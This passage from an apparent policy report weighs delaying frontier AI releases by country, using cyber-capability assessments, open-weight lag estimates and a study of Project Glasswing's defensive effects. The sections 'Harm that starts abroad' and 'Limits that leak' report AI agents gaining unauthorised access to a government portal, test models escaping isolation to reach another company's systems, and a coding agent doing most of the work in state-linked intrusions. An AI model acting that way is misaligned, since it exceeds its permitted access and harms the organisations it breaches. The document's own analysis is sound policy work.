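Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at adapting in this way. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. But they don't expect restrictions to be enough, since each capability gets cheaper over time. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

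Most adaptation protects only the place that does it. Rehearsing a grid restart in London doesn't help engineers restart the grid in Lusaka. A developer might reasonably decide that Britain can cope with a new model, but it can't infer much from that about Zambia. If developers and regulators judge a release by the resilience of the countries they live in, they may approve models that do serious damage in countries they never considered.

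The same attack also does more damage where expertise is scarce. A country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore a regional grid, and a hospital without its own technical staff may wait weeks for someone to clean its computers. Armed conflict increases the danger by giving more people a motive to misuse the model. A new government facing an insurgency might face a flood of false reports in a dozen languages and have no contacts at the companies that carry them.

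Some of this harm could last. Suppose a region recovering from a war sets up its first digital bank, and a rival group uses AI to rob it until customers go back to cash. A foreign company may later sell the region a well-protected system, but local engineers will have lost their chance to learn how to build one. Bernardi and colleagues similarly worry about harm that becomes difficult to reverse if society adapts too late, such as a wave of job losses that leads to political instability.

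The argument does not apply equally to all developing countries, since India and the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, differ greatly in their capacity to adapt. Some defences, such as software patches, are easy to copy. A shortage of technical skill can also protect a country a little, because fewer people there can turn a model into a weapon, but this protection shrinks as models do more of the work themselves.

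Weak resilience is a reason to expect more harm once a dangerous model exists, but that harm may still reach a country with weak resilience if the developer closes the model to customers there. Weak resilience is therefore at least as good a reason for caution about releasing the model anywhere as it is for making Zambia wait.

### Adaptation buffers

The best reason for a temporary delay is that it gives people time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when anyone can get it. Its length depends partly on the diffusion lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it appears in models anyone can obtain.

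Toner thinks the buffer before a dangerous ability spreads always ends, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. A government can hope to keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the best model in the world, since that cost keeps rising. But to stop novices from getting help with a bioweapon, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which more people can reach each year.

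She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

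Toner would therefore use the buffer for large preparation programmes. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack, checking orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Most of this work needs people and money more than access to the new model, so a country can start on it while it waits.

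The buffer gets longer if developers restrict the capability for longer or researchers predict it earlier. Early prediction has a large advantage for weaker countries because it doesn't take anything away from them. If British testers tell Zambia in March what a model will probably be able to do by June, Zambia gets three more months to prepare without anyone delaying a release.

Toner admits the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly and greatly improve the hacking ability of models people already have, or several new threats could arrive together. She still thinks using the time well is a better aim than trying to prevent the spread forever.

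Her argument gives only limited support to country-by-country release. The buffer ends when someone publishes a sufficiently capable open-weight model, and refusing Zambians a hosted model does little to delay that. If the developer lets Zambians use a hosted version with working safeguards, the dangerous capability is still restricted.

### How long is the diffusion lag?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber abilities.

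| Who measured it | Published | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

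The eight-month estimate from the American testing centre CAISI is for a single Chinese model, while Epoch tracks the best open-weight models at any given time. The two figures therefore conflict less than they seem to.

The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model from November 2025. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

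Attackers can save money as well as time. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but around 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with a closed model.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch's longer estimate in October is consistent with this warning, although Epoch used different tests. A government that relies on a delay should still plan for the shortest delay in the range, because it loses more by preparing too late than by preparing a few months early.

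### What the Kimi K3 assessment found

Open-weight models catch up sooner in some abilities than in others, which the average lag can hide. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2.

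| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing exploits | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the most serious level, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Full network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

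Kimi K3 was far behind on the hardest task, using a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code to run any program the attacker wanted. But it completed the whole network attack once, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do, in April. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the lag on this task was little more than three months.

The testers switched off the closed models' main safeguards to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal whose only alternative is a closed model with its safeguards on. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, so users could have removed even good safeguards.

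The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run company's because nobody was defending it, the attacker began with access to it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had a way in. Many clinics, schools and local governments run systems like these, especially in countries with few security specialists.

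This makes the buffer shorter for the countries that most need it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that known AI-assisted campaigns have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. A bank with a good security team may be safe until attackers get something like Mythos, but a clinic that hasn't updated its computers for two years may already be vulnerable to attackers using Kimi K3. Keeping Mythos out of the clinic's country therefore protects it much less.

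Slow repairs are also becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Browsers usually update themselves, so people in rich and poor countries get the repair at about the same time. Hospital and factory software often doesn't update itself, so countries with few specialists stay exposed for longer.

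### Harm that starts abroad

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. OpenAI apologised for both the access and the late notice. ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank, cites a Politico report that officials had warned all 104 main federal agencies on 27 May that AI was shortening the time available to fix flaws.

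Refusing every customer in Australia would not have made the portal any less exposed, because the agent belonged to OpenAI itself. Better containment at OpenAI might have prevented the incident, and prompt notice would have let Australian officials investigate three months sooner. The Australian government now wants AI companies to report such incidents to its cyber intelligence agency and the affected organisation, and hopes to introduce legislation before the end of the year.

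OpenAI offered Australia technical support, credits for cyber defence and a taskforce on incident reporting. Australia is rich, with capable security agencies and a parliament that could call an OpenAI executive to a hearing. A country without these advantages might get less help and never find out what had happened.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies contain and use their models. In July, OpenAI models in a supposedly isolated test environment reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame that decision and the poor isolation, and reject the popular claim that the models had "gone rogue". Releasing a model country by country does nothing to prevent this kind of failure, which can happen before the model has any customers.

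Ordinary crime crosses borders too. A ransomware gang can lock a hospital's files from another continent, and a pathogen made in one country can spread to all the others. Some harms depend more on local access to the model or the victim. A fraudster has to know the language and the payment system, a violent former partner usually lives nearby, and a patient can get bad medical advice from a chatbot only if the chatbot is available to them.

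### Limits that leak

A company can refuse service by location or ownership, but some excluded people will get through. Anthropic does not offer its services in China, yet in September 2025 it detected a group using Claude's coding agent against about thirty organisations. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the attackers succeeded in a small number of intrusions.

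Restrictions like these work better on people who obey rules. A hospital in an excluded country will normally accept that it can't have the model, while an intelligence service has the money and patience to look for a way to get access. Checking nationality is harder still, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it had to turn its models off for everyone.

A restriction can still be useful even if some people get around it. It stops casual offenders, and the developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse and close accounts, which is how OpenAI disrupted some hackers linked to governments. Developers can enforce much less once a model's weights are open. According to NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a section of a 2024 US government report, a country that wants to keep open-weight models out would have to block the foreign websites that host them. Doing so would heavily restrict the internet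 there.

### A simple model of delay

These considerations fit into a small illustrative model. The value to a country of delaying a release there by one month is:

**value = s·h − b − d**

Here *h* is the harm the country can expect from the model in a month, and *s* is the share of that harm that depends on access inside the country. The benefit people forgo by waiting is *b*, and *d* is the defence the country loses because its own security teams can't use the model. All the quantities except *s* have to be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

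Suppose that for Corvia, the invented country that waited until September, *h* is 10 and *b* and *d* are both 2. These numbers are made up to show how the model works.

| Situation in Corvia | s | d | Calculation | Value of one month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm comes from abroad | 0.3 | 2 | 3 − 2 − 2 | −1 |
| Most harm depends on local access | 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 2 − 2 | +2 |
| Most harm comes from abroad, but defenders have access | 0.3 | 0 | 3 − 2 − 0 | +1 |

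If 30% of the harm depends on local access, the delay makes Corvia slightly worse off, because it prevents 3 units of harm but Corvians lose 4 units of benefit and defence. If the share is 60%, the delay prevents 6 units of harm and is worthwhile. The break-even share is (*b* + *d*)/*h*, which is 40% with these numbers.

Giving Corvia's defenders trusted access changes the first result from −1 to +1 and lowers the break-even share to 20%. This assumes that they can use the AI skillfully and that nobody misuses their access. How much defenders gain in practice is an empirical question. In the model, a delay with exceptions for defenders is better than a complete delay whenever *d* is greater than the extra harm from the exceptions.

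Leaks reduce the harm that a delay prevents. Suppose that a model would cause 10 units of harm in a country, and 6 of them depend on local access. If people get around the restriction and cause a third of those 6 anyway, the delay prevents only 4. If the delay also causes 4 units of losses, the leaks reduce its net value from +2 to zero.

Weak safety infrastructure affects more than one part of the formula. It raises *h*, because attacks do more damage and repairs take longer. If *h* doubles to 20 and only 30% of it depends on local access, a month's delay is worth 6 − 2 − 2 = +2. This illustrates the argument from weak resilience and shows that a delay can be right for a vulnerable country even when most of the danger comes from abroad. But 14 of the 20 units of harm still reach Corvia during the delay, so the delay doesn't make the country safe.

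The other terms could be larger or smaller in a country with weak safeguards. A country with few security specialists may lose little defence by waiting, because nobody there would have had time to use the model for that purpose, but a country with few doctors or programmers may forgo a larger benefit. A developer therefore can't tell whether a delay would help Corvians just from knowing that Corvia has weak infrastructure. It would also need to work out which harms it fears and where the people who would cause them are.

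Open-weight models can replace some of the lost defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That reply is more relevant to Corvia, because a rural hospital lacks the expert staff that Hugging Face has to put a new model to work during an emergency.

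The model leaves out harm that people in Corvia would do to other countries, which could justify a delay to protect those countries. It also counts only average harm, although a small chance of a catastrophe may deserve more weight than it gets in an average.

### Delaying the release everywhere

A worldwide delay would also stop many foreign attackers, which would raise *s* towards 1. If defenders could still use the model, a month's delay could be worth up to 10 − 2 = +8 to Corvia. The true figure would be lower because the developer's own agents could still cause harm, as in the Medicare incident, and someone could steal the model.

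But a worldwide delay would also make every country forgo the model's benefit. Suppose nine other countries are each prepared well enough to expect a monthly harm of only 1. Each would avoid that harm but forgo a benefit of 2, so each would lose 1 overall. Corvia would gain 8 and the others would lose 9 between them, for a total of −1. Corvia would strongly prefer the delay, while the other nine would rather release the model and leave Corvia to deal with the harm.

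The result depends on what the model can do. If it could help someone create a contagious pathogen, the other countries would be in danger too. With an expected harm of 4, each would gain 2 from the delay, so none would be making a sacrifice for Corvia. A worldwide delay therefore makes most sense for abilities that threaten every country. When only a few countries are in serious danger, the others may lose less by sending them help than by giving up the model.

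### When the lag runs out

Neither kind of delay can prevent much harm once a similar model is freely available. Take the case in which a month's delay is worth +2 to Corvia, and suppose the diffusion lag is four months. The first four months of delay are worth +8. If the developer makes Corvia wait a year, the remaining eight months prevent no further harm from that capability, but Corvians may still go without the benefit and the defence. In the worst case they lose 4 a month, or 32 in total, so the year's delay is worth −24.

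The loss would be smaller if Corvians could use the open-weight model themselves. Many couldn't, because large models need expensive machines. Criminals need these machines too, but a few well-equipped groups abroad can attack the whole country.

Another danger is that if Corvia never gets the closed model, Corvians may first encounter the new capability in an open-weight model, without the closed model's filters or a company watching for misuse. Governments have also paid more attention to closed models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open-weight models so far.

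New models appear every few months, so a country that waits for each one may always be behind. A delay meant to last four months then becomes a standing rule that Corvians use older models. The formula may still favour that rule in any given month, but the developer should say openly that this is the policy.

### Using the wait to prepare

Preparation gives Corvia a benefit that lasts after the release. Suppose its hospitals use the four months to install missing updates, test their backups and agree on whom to call in an emergency, and this lowers the expected harm from 10 a month to 8. That would save 24 units in the first year, three times as much as the +8 from the delay itself. It would also reduce harm from attackers abroad, which a delay in Corvia can't do.

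If Corvia's government would have prepared just as quickly without a delay, the delay's only benefit is the harm it prevents in the meantime. A delay does more good if it prompts the government to prepare, for instance because the developer promises to pay for part of the work and to open the service on a fixed date. A developer that says it is holding back to protect Corvia should be willing to spend some money on that protection.

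Four to eight months is enough time to test backups and replace default passwords, but not to train thousands of security specialists or rebuild a health system. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They note that society took decades to act on the harm from smoking even after people widely understood it. A warning only starts this cycle. The Medicare breach happened a few weeks after Australia's 104 agencies received theirs.

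Somebody also has to check whether the preparation has worked. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's resilience to advanced AI. Researchers first define the outcome they care about, such as coping with a particular shock, and the capacities that should influence it, then design ways to measure them. For Corvia, useful measurements might be how many days its hospitals take to install an urgent security update, and how many hospitals can restore their records from a backup during an unannounced test. If the developer and the government agree on targets before the wait begins, Corvians can see whether the delay is helping and object if it continues after the country has met the targets.

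## What did early access do for those who had it and those who did not?

Large American firms with early access to Mythos published about twice as many flaws in their own software as they otherwise would have, according to a study that compared them with firms left out. People in other countries also benefit when they install the fixes. They gain much less if their ministries and hospitals depend on software that nobody else uses, or on equipment from companies that Anthropic excludes.

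### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders and attackers search the same code for the same flaws. An attacker who finds one can use it at once, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get users to install it. If both sides receive a better search tool on the same day, attackers may exploit the flaws it finds before the fixes are installed. Differential access is meant to prevent this by giving defenders the tool first.

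The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed this for cybersecurity in May 2025 in *Asymmetry by Design*. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* warns that attackers may adopt AI faster than defenders, and recommends that governments promote the use of AI in defence as well as limit access to its most dangerous abilities.

Ten months after the proposal, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* expects programmes like this to help all defenders, because so many of them run the partners' software. But it points out that developers choose their partners without the classified threat intelligence that governments have. The people who made the proposal complained in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into better defence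 at the organisations that need it most.

### A comparison with firms that were left out

In November 2026 Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London published *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which measures what Glasswing's partners did with the model. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 in a public international list that assigns each disclosed software flaw a CVE number. Each entry gives the date and the product affected, and often names whoever found the flaw. He added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database, and used two catalogues of known attacks to see which flaws attackers had exploited.

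Mosk's main group consists of 13 firms: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Because AI tools improved for everyone in 2026, he needed a comparison group to separate the effect of Mythos from that general improvement. He chose 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers, because Anthropic's rules barred all of them from using Mythos for the whole period. The comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

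This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a partner's monthly disclosures rise from 20 to 50, which is 2.5 times as many, while a Chinese firm's rise from 4 to 5, or 1.25 times as many. If the partner would otherwise have grown at the Chinese firm's rate, access doubled its disclosures, since 2.5 divided by 1.25 is 2. Mosk does the same for all the firms at once with this equation:

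**log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access**

*N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed disclosures at every firm. *Access* is 1 once a firm has Mythos and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra growth at firms with the model. Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2.

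The calculation assumes that both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk looked for signs that it was wrong. The groups showed no clear divergence in the months before the partners got the model. They diverged in March 2026, when the partners were already using Mythos ahead of the public announcement. When Mosk treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. His original result also held when he left out any one of the 13 firms.

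Mosk repeated the comparison with 26 large firms from outside China, among them Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. This comparison stops in May 2026 because some of them may have joined Glasswing in the June expansion. He also tried adding Russian firms to the Chinese group, but they had only ten flaws in the public record for the period, and including them made no difference.

### What the partners gained

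| Outcome for firms with access | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120%, or 36 more per firm and month | Chinese firms |
| Flaws disclosed, to May only | Up about 40% | 26 large non-Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Up about 150%, or 23 more per firm and month | Chinese firms |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | Chinese firms |
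| Number of flaws exploited within three months | No clear change | 26 large non-Chinese firms |
| Time taken to fix reported flaws | No slowdown | Other vendors |

High-impact flaws, which let an attacker do more damage, rose more than the total number of flaws. The partners also disclosed many more flaws of the kind that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file. The firms' own security teams went from publishing about 4 flaws per firm each month to publishing 32. Most of these were probably new discoveries, since the typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

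Some partners gained far more than others. Flaws disclosed in Google's products rose from 70 a month before the launch to 671 from June to September, and in Microsoft's from 100 to 592. Those in the Linux Foundation's rose only from about 9 to 10. Mosk's main method weights each firm equally, so Google and Microsoft don't dominate the result. A version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws gives an overall increase of about threefold.

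The partners fixed flaws no more slowly than before, at least those in the public record. Mosk studied flaws that outside researchers had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys such reports and passes them to the software's maker, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Debian, Ubuntu and other Linux distributors, whose security teams had no access to Mythos, still passed on the partners' fixes in a median of one day.

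The share of exploited flaws can fall simply because firms disclose more flaws. If firms disclose 1,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 14 of them, the share is 1.4%. If firms disclose 2,200 the next year and attackers exploit the same 14, the share falls to 0.6%, although nobody is any safer from those 14 attacks. Something like this probably happened, because the number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. His figures can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

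This is still mildly good news, since the partners removed flaws that attackers might have found later, and the many disclosures did not lead to a surge in attacks. If early repairs do prevent attacks, the benefit may take longer to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already prepared much of what they used between April and September.

### Where the outside researchers went

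Many people who find flaws don't work for the company that made the software. They report what they find in return for credit and often a payment, called a bug bounty. These researchers had no access to Mythos but suddenly had to compete with companies that did.

Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who report software flaws. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than those who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Researchers therefore moved some of their work to software that Mythos had not reached, including a small amount to Chinese products.

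The effect on each researcher was small. Even for those who had done most of their work on the partners' code, it was about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. Most of the new targets were products in the international record, so the researchers were unlikely to turn to a government database in a small country.

### How far to trust the result

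The study is a single working paper without peer review, and its main estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. The estimated rise in the partners' disclosures is 40% instead of 120% when they are compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. That comparison covers a shorter period, which explains part of the gap because the partners' disclosures grew most after May. Some of the 26 firms may also have already had Mythos. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, one of Mosk's 26, had used it to find 2,000 bugs. If others in the group had it too, the 40% estimate is too low.

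The Chinese comparison has a different problem because Chinese firms were barred from all of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which the public could use from February. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onward, his estimate for Mythos fell from about 120% to about 63%. That may be too low, since the February effect then includes the partners' early use of Mythos in March. Either way, some of the gap between American and Chinese firms probably comes from Anthropic's general ban and would have existed without Glasswing.

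China also has its own disclosure rules, which require vendors to report a flaw to a ministry within two days and bar researchers from publishing details before there is a fix. Stricter enforcement of these rules after April would have made Mythos look more powerful than it was. Mosk found no sign of stricter enforcement, and Chinese firms' total disclosures rose from 157 per month before the launch to 193 per month after it. But he can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

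Anthropic chose its partners, and most of them already had large security teams. A water company with two programmers might find just as many flaws but fix hardly any. The 13 firms also received three times as many reports from outsiders, up from 18 to 54 per firm each month, although those outsiders did not have Mythos. Other AI tools and the publicity around Glasswing may explain some of that increase.

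The study also counts disclosures, which are a small and uneven sample of existing flaws. The public record shows no Cloudflare flaws for April and May, when the company was finding thousands of bugs. Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the fixes.

### Other counts

Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 organisations. The June total, which The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* puts at about 1,500, was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch's count supports Mosk's finding that disclosures surged, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the surge came from Mythos. Epoch thinks greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the surge.

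Anthropic's figures are much larger because they include unpublished flaws. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The two figures cover different firms and levels of severity, but most of what the partners found was evidently still secret. Companies usually keep a flaw private for up to 90 days while they fix it. The 10,000 is Anthropic's own total, and outsiders can't check it until the partners publish the flaws.

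Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Openwall (2026) recorded Anthropic's count on 22 May, when the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and the projects had patched 97 of those flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, with 629 flaws patched. The patched share had doubled from 6% but was still only 12%.

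Some of the remaining reports were recent, some may be false alarms, and Anthropic may not know of every repair. But volunteers maintain many of these projects, and in May some of them had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. Mosk's finding that repairs kept up is consistent with this, because he measured flaws that had reached the public record, often at some of the richest companies in the world. A country that relies on free software may have to wait much longer for similar repairs.

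### How a repair crosses borders

DHIS2 is an open-source system that health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect data from clinics. Anthropic's models found a serious flaw in it, which the company reported to the developers. NVD's *CVE-2026-55084 Detail* shows that a user with a login and access to a certain kind of saved query could insert extra commands into the query and read restricted parts of the database. OSV's *CVE-2026-55084* (2026) lists the flaw as made public on 21 July, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

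Suppose the health ministry of Corvia, the invented country from earlier sections, runs DHIS2, and Corvia's national response team has four people. The team did nothing to find the flaw and did not need Mythos. But it has to notice the announcement, when the international list of flaws has grown by an average of more than 5,000 a month since January 2024. Then it has to find out which version the ministry runs and persuade someone there to back up the database, test the update and install it. Until the update is installed, the ministry can remove access to the saved queries from staff who don't need them.

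Corvia may be running an old version because it has customised the system or has nobody to upgrade it. The developers of DHIS2 seem to have considered such users. NVD's *CVE-2026-55082 Detail* records that on 9 June they fixed a closely related flaw even in three older versions they had stopped supporting. Those fixes may have helped a country like Corvia more than an early licence for Mythos would have.

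Response teams can learn from one another's warnings. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* told readers in Thailand about a critical flaw in wolfSSL, open-source security software used in billions of devices. Mythos had worked out how an attacker could use the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The developers of wolfSSL have fixed the flaw, but a router that contains the software stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the fix in an update and the owner installs it. Few people know what software their router contains or that it needs to be fixed.

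Attackers can also learn where to look from a published repair. Mosk compared the partners with the large non-Chinese firms and found that public exploit code, which shows how to use a flaw, grew about as fast as the partners' disclosures. He found no matching rise in attacks on the partners' products, but he could not see which countries had installed the repairs. Glasswing could therefore make a well-staffed country safer while giving Corvia more urgent work than four people can do.

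### A flaw that only one country can fix

In another invented example, a small local company wrote Corvia's land registry, which has the same kind of flaw as DHIS2. No other country uses the software, so no foreign company will search it for flaws and no repair will arrive from abroad. Few outside researchers know it exists.

If the response team looks for the flaw, it has a fair chance of finding it without Mythos. Automatic scanners have found simple flaws of this type for years, and Anthropic says many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. Mythos would help more with subtle ones, such as an official's account that can change records in the wrong district. The team would first have to get the code from the company, and a small contractor may not want to hand it over.

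The speed of the repair then depended partly on whether the software's original developers were still available. Companies that scanned their own code with an ordinary Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this went faster than its open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. The company that wrote the land registry's software could also fix its own code quickly if it is still in business. If it has closed, the government has to pay a programmer to learn the system before anyone can safely change it.

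If nobody looks for the flaw, a criminal may find it first, and officials may notice only when a family discovers that a stranger owns its house. The attack would probably never appear in the catalogues that Mosk used, because the international list has no entry for the registry's software.

For DHIS2, Corvia mainly needs people to install updates, and early access to Mythos would do little to help with that. For the land registry, it needs both a good search tool and someone who can repair what the tool finds, so scan results from a developer would meet only the first need.

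### Equipment from excluded companies

Some widely used products also went unchecked by Mythos because of who makes them. In a 2026 paper on Africa and cybersecurity, Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. He thinks African governments had good reasons to choose Chinese suppliers, which offered competitive equipment, faster construction and better financing than Western rivals. The governments could not have known when they signed the contracts that an American company would later deny those suppliers its best tool for finding flaws.

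Cisco and Huawei both make network equipment, but only Cisco had Mythos. According to Mosk's figures, Cisco disclosed about 28 flaws a month before the launch and 75 a month from June to September, while Huawei's disclosures fell from about 19 a month to 12. Huawei may have found flaws that it didn't publish, or there may have been fewer to find. But if Mythos would have found flaws in Huawei's equipment as it did in Cisco's, people who rely on African telephone networks that use Huawei's equipment are still exposed to them.

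A telephone company can't replace a national network in a few months. Anthropic could reduce the risk without giving Huawei the model, for example by letting a trusted third party scan the equipment's software and report what it finds. Huawei would have to agree to share its code, and the rule against giving details of flaws to overseas organisations other than the vendor might complicate the arrangement.

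### Will attackers get there first?

Gorsky's main argument is that Africans will face attackers equipped with models like Mythos before they have defences to match. African defenders can't use Mythos while it is restricted, but once similar models spread, attackers can use them immediately, without passing security checks. Africa would not have time to prepare, because training enough specialists and building enough data centres takes years.

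His only support for the speed of this is a forecast by Anthropic, which restricted the model. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), possibly without safeguards. Anthropic knows the technology well, but it benefits if people think its restricted model is dangerous and will soon have rivals. Independent estimates that open-weight models lag four to eight months behind make the forecast plausible, but they don't show who will use those models first.

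Parts of the argument Gorsky presented in June need correcting or updating. He dates the first use of Mythos to autumn 2025, several months too early. He also treats Africa's exclusion as a fact, but Anthropic has never named most of its partners, so outsiders can only say that no African organisation appears on the public lists. Since October, two months before the earliest date in the forecast, security teams in countries Anthropic serves have been able to apply for a restricted model themselves. Nobody has published how many African teams applied or were accepted.

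An open-weight model would also reach African defenders on the same day as attackers. Their main constraint would then be a shortage of skilled people rather than a lack of permission. By Gorsky's own figures, Africa has fewer than 300,000 security professionals, and only about 11% of its graduates have had formal digital training. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this shortage favours attackers because one group can try the same method on thousands of weak targets, while each target has to defend its own untidy mix of old software and devices.

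No study has tested whether attackers are getting ahead in the excluded countries. Mosk's attack figures can't settle the question because they depend on what American agencies and security companies notice. Even for Chinese products, the first evidence of an attack typically came 175 days after a flaw was published, compared with the same day for the partners' products. The rise in African deepfake fraud that Gorsky reports doesn't settle it either, because a criminal can fake a customer's face without finding a flaw in the bank's software. A proper test would compare break-ins at similar banks and hospitals in countries with and without access, before and after a model like Mythos became free to download.

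Gorsky wants African governments to use the next few months to join international arrangements for sharing information about threats, without waiting for such a test. They can do this much sooner than they can train a new workforce. For Corvia's team of four, the most useful message might be a short list of the flaws, out of this month's 5,000, that attackers are already using against nearby health ministries.

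## What does a country lose by waiting?

A country that gets a new AI model a few months late probably loses little of the benefit researchers have measured in poorer countries, because that benefit came from older, simpler systems. The loss is larger if the country can't rely on keeping a model once it has one, or if its businesses and ministries move to models with weaker safeguards while they wait. It also depends on how many people have the electricity, internet connection and skills to use AI.

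### What AI has achieved in poorer countries

In Ghana, pupils can practise mathematics with Rori, an AI tutor that works by text message on basic phones. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, about 35 hours in total, produced nearly a full year's learning. The practice cost about $5 per pupil.

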